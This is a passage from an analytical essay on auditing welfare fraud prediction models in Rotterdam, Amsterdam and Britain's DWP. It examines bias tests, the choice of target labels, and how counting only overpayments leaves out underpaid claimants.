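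The method can also be run forwards, as another way to compare targets. With the welfare weights held fixed, a policy that valued only schooling would have given priority to smaller and richer households. Missed school days would have fallen from 0.169 to 0.146 a month per child, with slightly lower consumption. Most people would reject that as an anti-poverty programme, and the reason is easier to see from the list of households than from the phrase "maximise school attendance".

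Few agencies have the data for any of this. The method works best with a randomised trial, and the Mexican study used surveys of several thousand households. The study assumed that every household cost the same to help, which was nearly true in PROGRESA but would be badly wrong for tax audits. It also assumed that the effect on other households didn't depend on which household was helped, although families in the programme shared money with their neighbours.

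For an audit of omitted values, the method's most important assumption is that either the programme had no effect on unmeasured outcomes or the policy didn't value them. Björkegren and colleagues give long-term investment as an outcome they could have added. If some families spent less now to invest, the main analysis would miss part of what they gained and could misstate the weight on those families.

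### Values without a column

An auditor can only re-rank people on an outcome that somebody recorded. In the child protection example, no column in the county's data measures how frightened an innocent family was during an investigation. Training models on every column would not reveal that fear, Coston's test can't use it as an outcome, and a calculation of implied weights would treat it as zero.

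The agency could start recording it, for example by surveying a random sample of families after their investigations close. The answers would give the auditor something to compare, though families might not speak freely to an agency that can take their children. Someone would also have to think of the question first, and the families are the most likely to do so.

Procedural duties are harder to find this way, because a fair procedure and an unfair one can produce the same data. The unfair one may even look better in the data. If a benefits office stops telling people why it has cut their payments and fewer of them challenge its mistakes, more wrong decisions will stay in the records as correct ones, and the model may appear to improve.

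Data can help once someone has identified the duty from a statute or court ruling. An auditor can compare the date of each letter with the date of the decision, count the letters that came back undelivered, and check whether anyone opened the replies. These checks would have exposed much of what went wrong in Michigan. But they don't show whether the person could understand the letter, or whether the official who read the reply was willing to change the decision.

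## What audits of welfare fraud models asked and missed

Welfare fraud models show how these audits work in practice, because several agencies have opened a model to outsiders or published their own checks. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the model and ran it themselves, while in Amsterdam the city ran the journalists' tests for them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) released its own analysis, which the National Audit Office then reviewed. Nearly all of this work compared how the models treated different groups, and very little of it tested whether the agencies had chosen the right thing to predict.

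### What "incorrect" includes

A welfare fraud model usually learns from past investigations. Its label is 1 if an investigator found the claim incorrect and 0 if not, so a person who hid a job and a person who misread a form both get a 1.

DWP separates fraud from error in its annual statistics, which are based on a specialist team's checks of a sample of claims. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) counts an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong information or failed to report a change, should have understood that it mattered, and gave at least some grounds for suspecting intent. Without such grounds, it is claimant error. If a public body made the mistake, it is official error. In the year to March 2026, DWP overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2 percent of its benefit spending. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percentage points, claimant error for 0.6 and official error for 0.4,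 so almost a third of the overpaid money involved no suspected fraud. DWP excluded another £1.03 billion of overpaid disability benefit from the total because it wouldn't expect those claimants to know they had a change to report.

A label that combines honest mistakes with deliberate fraud makes sense if an agency only wants to correct payments, since a wrong payment is wrong whatever the claimant intended. It is harder to defend if the agency calls the result a fraud score and treats high scorers as suspects. But training only on deliberate fraud would require investigators to judge intent, and they may suspect some groups more readily than others.

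A claimant whom the agency underpays is usually labelled 0. DWP underpaid claimants by £1.2 billion in the same year through its own mistakes. It separately reports money that claimants miss through their mistakes, which it calls unfulfilled eligibility. That probably explains why *DWP follow-up* (2026), from the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, gives a much larger figure for underpayments, £4.9 billion in 2024-25.

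Even the larger figure leaves out eligible people who never claim. DWP's *Background information and methodology note unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* explains that staff review a random sample of existing cases, which can't include people who never applied. The label also omits the effect of an investigation on a person whose claim turns out to be correct.

### Rotterdam's list of a thousand people

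Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Investigators checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, spent nearly two years getting access to the model. Its account, *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, describes how the city handed over the code, the list of 315 inputs, its performance reports and eventually the model itself. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent charts of the data in a web page whose source code accidentally contained the real records, without the labels.

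The journalists had the model and the records, so they could change one fact about everyone and compare the scores. For example, they scored two copies of the data, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the highest-risk tenth. When the journalists changed all the inputs that measured Dutch skills, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in it as a profile of a single Dutch man.

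This method shows exactly how a model responds to a trait, though it can create unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. It can't show whether the higher scores were mistaken. The journalists needed to know who had broken the rules to determine that, but the city withheld this information on privacy grounds. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it could test whether women scored higher than men but not whether investigators found more violations among women.

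The city's own documents contain stronger evidence against the model. When Rotterdam investigated people at random, it found some violation in about 21 percent of cases. It rated the model as 50 percent better than random selection, which implies violations in about 32 percent of cases. Roughly two-thirds of the people on the model's list would therefore have broken no rule. Age affected the scores more than any other input, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative dataset of the same size.

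Lighthouse Reports noted that the "fraud" label included accidental violations. It also warned that the label reflected how the city had chosen people to investigate, which included anonymous tips and campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. But Lighthouse didn't have the labels, so it couldn't re-rank people on a different outcome.

Rotterdam's reply suggests what that outcome might have been. The city said it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody would receive "too much or too little income for too long." A label that records whether a claimant broke the rules covers only part of that aim. If the city mistakenly paid someone too little, that person's label would be 0, meaning they had broken no rules.

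Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. The city told the journalists that its own tests had found bias it couldn't remove, although it had never run a script in its code that checked for over-represented groups. According to a WIRED article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, outside auditors had also found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Comparing scores between groups would not have revealed this lack of notice.

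### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam took much more care. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications to find those that deserved an investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, with 15 inputs, none of which stated a person's gender or ethnic background. An employee checked every application that the model flagged.

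Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
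| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This brought one of the omitted values into the design, but the city was deciding only how to share the burden between groups, not how much of it was acceptable.

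To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data had 100 applicants with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to have 50. The city adjusted the remaining cases in the opposite direction. On test data, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged before the change, and the rates were almost equal afterwards.

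Then the city used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations, but the share that found a problem was almost the same as caseworkers had achieved. The city shelved the model in late November 2023.

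The extra investigations probably happened because more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of real applicants. A cutoff that suited the training data was therefore too low for the public, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The city also couldn't compare the model with its caseworkers on the same applications, because the model had completely replaced their screening during the pilot. Sending a random half of applications to caseworkers would have made that comparison possible.

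All four measures in the table treat the city's labels as the truth, though the city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 53. According to the labels, 35 of those flags were right and 18 were wrong. If caseworkers had been mistaken about a tenth of the 35, the model would have wrongly flagged about 21 people, but the city's bias tests would still have shown 18. Reweighting the cases doesn't solve this, because it changes how much each label counts without checking whether any label is correct.

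The City of Amsterdam promised in its public register of algorithms to decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for residents. The pilot could show how many people the city investigated and how often it found something. It did not measure how investigations affected people, or whether the prospect of being investigated stopped eligible people from applying.

Amsterdam's openness allowed a much better audit than was possible in Rotterdam. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals for eight demographic characteristics. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But other agencies could use the same arrangement, and it would work just as well for re-ranking applicants by another target variable.

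### A British model that predicts refusals

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. Since May 2022, DWP has used a model to flag risky requests, which a member of staff then approves or refuses.

According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record, the department built the target from the results of past requests. When it evaluates the model, it counts a flagged request as a correct prediction if staff refused it. The department therefore judges the model against its own decisions, much as the Allegheny County tool is judged against removals that the county helped bring about. Staff don't see the score or know that the model sent them the request, and they also receive some requests that it rated low-risk, so the score can't sway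 them. This is a good safeguard, but if staff wrongly refuse a flagged request for other reasons, the evaluation still counts the prediction as correct.

Campaigners had to use freedom of information law to get an early fairness analysis. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that it found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. After pressure from the Public Accounts Committee, DWP published a fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering the year to March 2025. The table shows how many times as likely each group was to be flagged, and how many times as likely a flag was to be correct.

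| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers a result good if both numbers are above 1 or both are below 1. The model fails this test for people over 45 and for non-UK nationals, and DWP promised to retrain it.

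The same test finds no problem with how the model treats couples, which looks like a mistake. Suppose the model flags 100 in every 10,000 single claimants and staff refuse half of the flagged requests. It would flag 83 in every 10,000 couples, and staff would refuse about 10. Staff would therefore review and then approve 73 couples but only 50 single claimants. Couples are more likely to be reviewed and then approved whenever staff refuse more than about a fifth of flagged single claimants. People aged 55 to 65 are at least 2.8 times as likely as people aged 35 to 44 to be reviewed and then approved, whatever the refusal rate.

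The department could test only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. Amnesty International objected that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

DWP measured one burden on honest claimants, the delay in payment. Half of the people the model flagged and staff approved got their money within a day of asking, while most others got it the same day. That delay seems modest, though a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. The analysis doesn't measure wrongful refusals, because it counts every refusal as correct. People who are wrongly refused can apply again, and a refusal doesn't end their Universal Credit claim.

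An independent recheck of some refused requests would show how accurate the label is. DWP doesn't sample advances at random either, so it can't say precisely how many are fraudulent. Its most senior official acknowledged this in a letter to the committee (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refusals, or around £700 each. The department paid out £800 million in advances in a single year.

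### Reviews that count savings

A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, checks existing Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million, about £505 a review. The estimate includes future overpayments that the department expects to have prevented.

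In 2024-25, staff found 20 percent of the reviewed claims incorrect. DWP had expected 24 percent, the same rate it found in a random sample of claims. This looks like a poor result for a programme that targets risky claims, but DWP replied that the random sample counts any error above 10p, while its reviewers look for large errors. The reply is fair, although four out of five reviewed claims were still correct. Like the IRS, DWP had to choose between finding the most errors and finding the most money.

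The auditors examined group differences in the advances model and concluded that DWP was referring too many older people and non-UK nationals. They also checked whether the department had met its savings targets. But they excluded underpayments from the study, so they judged the programme mostly by its own objective. Their office does consider underpayments when it audits the department's accounts, and the committee planned to ask about them at its December 2025 hearing.

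Ministers state a broader goal than the savings target. In a May 2026 debate, the government said its aim was that "the right people are paid the right amount, at the right time" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that measures against fraud and error are supposed to return at least £3 for every £1 spent (*Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). Under that rule, a review that finds an underpaid claimant counts as a loss, because the government pays for both the reviewer's time and the arrears.

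The savings figure also leaves out what the reviews do to people. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson's *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had gone through it. In December, Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) reported that the department had repeatedly reviewed a woman's claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Neither source can show how common such harms are.

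DWP is now testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for these reviews, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on November 19. The department says staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, a member of Parliament had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the results differed between protected groups. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. It may have been relying on the fact that the advances model sends its cases to a caseworker and not to a fraud investigator. That distinction may not matter to a claimant waiting for money.

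An auditor of the new model should ask now, while changes are still easy to make, whether the label "incorrect" includes claims on which DWP has paid too little.

### Why agencies use these models

An agency can't investigate everyone. DWP argues in its fairness assessment that it has a clear obligation to protect public money, and that demanding full evidence from everybody before paying an advance would delay payment to every honest claimant. Its auditors also put pressure on it, having issued a qualified opinion on its accounts for 37 years in a row because of fraud and error.

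Without a model, people choose whom to investigate, and they have biases too. Amsterdam found that its caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. The tips and neighbourhood campaigns that Rotterdam used to select people were not neutral either. Random selection gives everyone the same chance of being investigated but finds fewer violations. On Rotterdam's figures, 1,000 random investigations would find about 210, compared with about 315 using the model.

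These are good reasons to have some method of selecting cases, and an auditor should compare a model with the method it would replace. But they don't justify a target that includes only overpayments. The National Audit Office describes DWP's legal duty as paying people on time, in full and according to the law, and it treats underpayments as irregular, just as it does overpayments.

### Errors in both directions

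Let eᵢ be what an agency pays person i minus what it should pay. A programme that counts only overpayments tries to find as much as it can of

max(eᵢ, 0)

while a programme that wants correct payments would look for

|eᵢ|

Suppose an office can review 100 claims and has to choose between two lists. The first includes 30 people the office overpays by £1,000 each. The second includes 24 people it overpays and 10 it underpays, also by £1,000 each. Reviewing the first list saves £30,000, while reviewing the second saves £24,000, or £14,000 after the office pays the arrears. But the second review corrects £34,000 of errors, compared with £30,000 for the first.

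Training the model to find any error might make less difference in Universal Credit than hoped. DWP estimates that it overpays 21 in every 100 claims and underpays 2 through official error, so the model would still learn mostly about overpayments. Ranking claims by the size of the error wouldn't help, because the same statistics imply that the average underpayment is only about half the average overpayment. The change would make a much bigger difference for Disability Living Allowance, where DWP underpays 7 in every 100 claims and overpays 2.

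To reach underpaid people on Universal Credit, the department could give a pound owed to a claimant more weight than a pound owed to the state, on the grounds that the claimant needs it more. It could also set aside some reviews for claims flagged by a separate model that predicts only underpayments. If staff picked claims at random, they would have to check about 50 to find one that was underpaid through official error. A model three times better than chance would cut that to about 17. Staff might be able to correct some of these errors, such as a wrong rent amount, from the department's own files, without putting the claimant through a full review.

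Training such a model requires examples, and fraud investigations seldom produce them. DWP's annual random checks do, but at a rate of about 2 in 100, so a sample of 5,000 claims would contain about 100. The department would also have to accept a programme that raises spending. Correcting every Universal Credit underpayment caused by official error would have cost £350 million in the year to March 2026, and correcting those caused by claimants' own mistakes would have added to that. DWP expects to spend between £300 million and £400 million a year on Targeted Case Review and to save around ten times as much. A finance ministry that funds only work with a threefold return would reject the proposal unless someone told it to count paying people correctly as part of the return.

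Mistakes by staff would be a natural place for an audit to start. In its 2026 report, the committee criticised DWP's plans for focusing too little on them, according to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*.

Labels on existing claims can't identify people who have never made a claim. An agency would have to search other records, such as tax data, for people who seem eligible, which means examining the affairs of people who haven't asked it for anything. The agency could then write to them, though, and a letter about a benefit someone can't have does less harm than an unnecessary visit from a fraud investigator.
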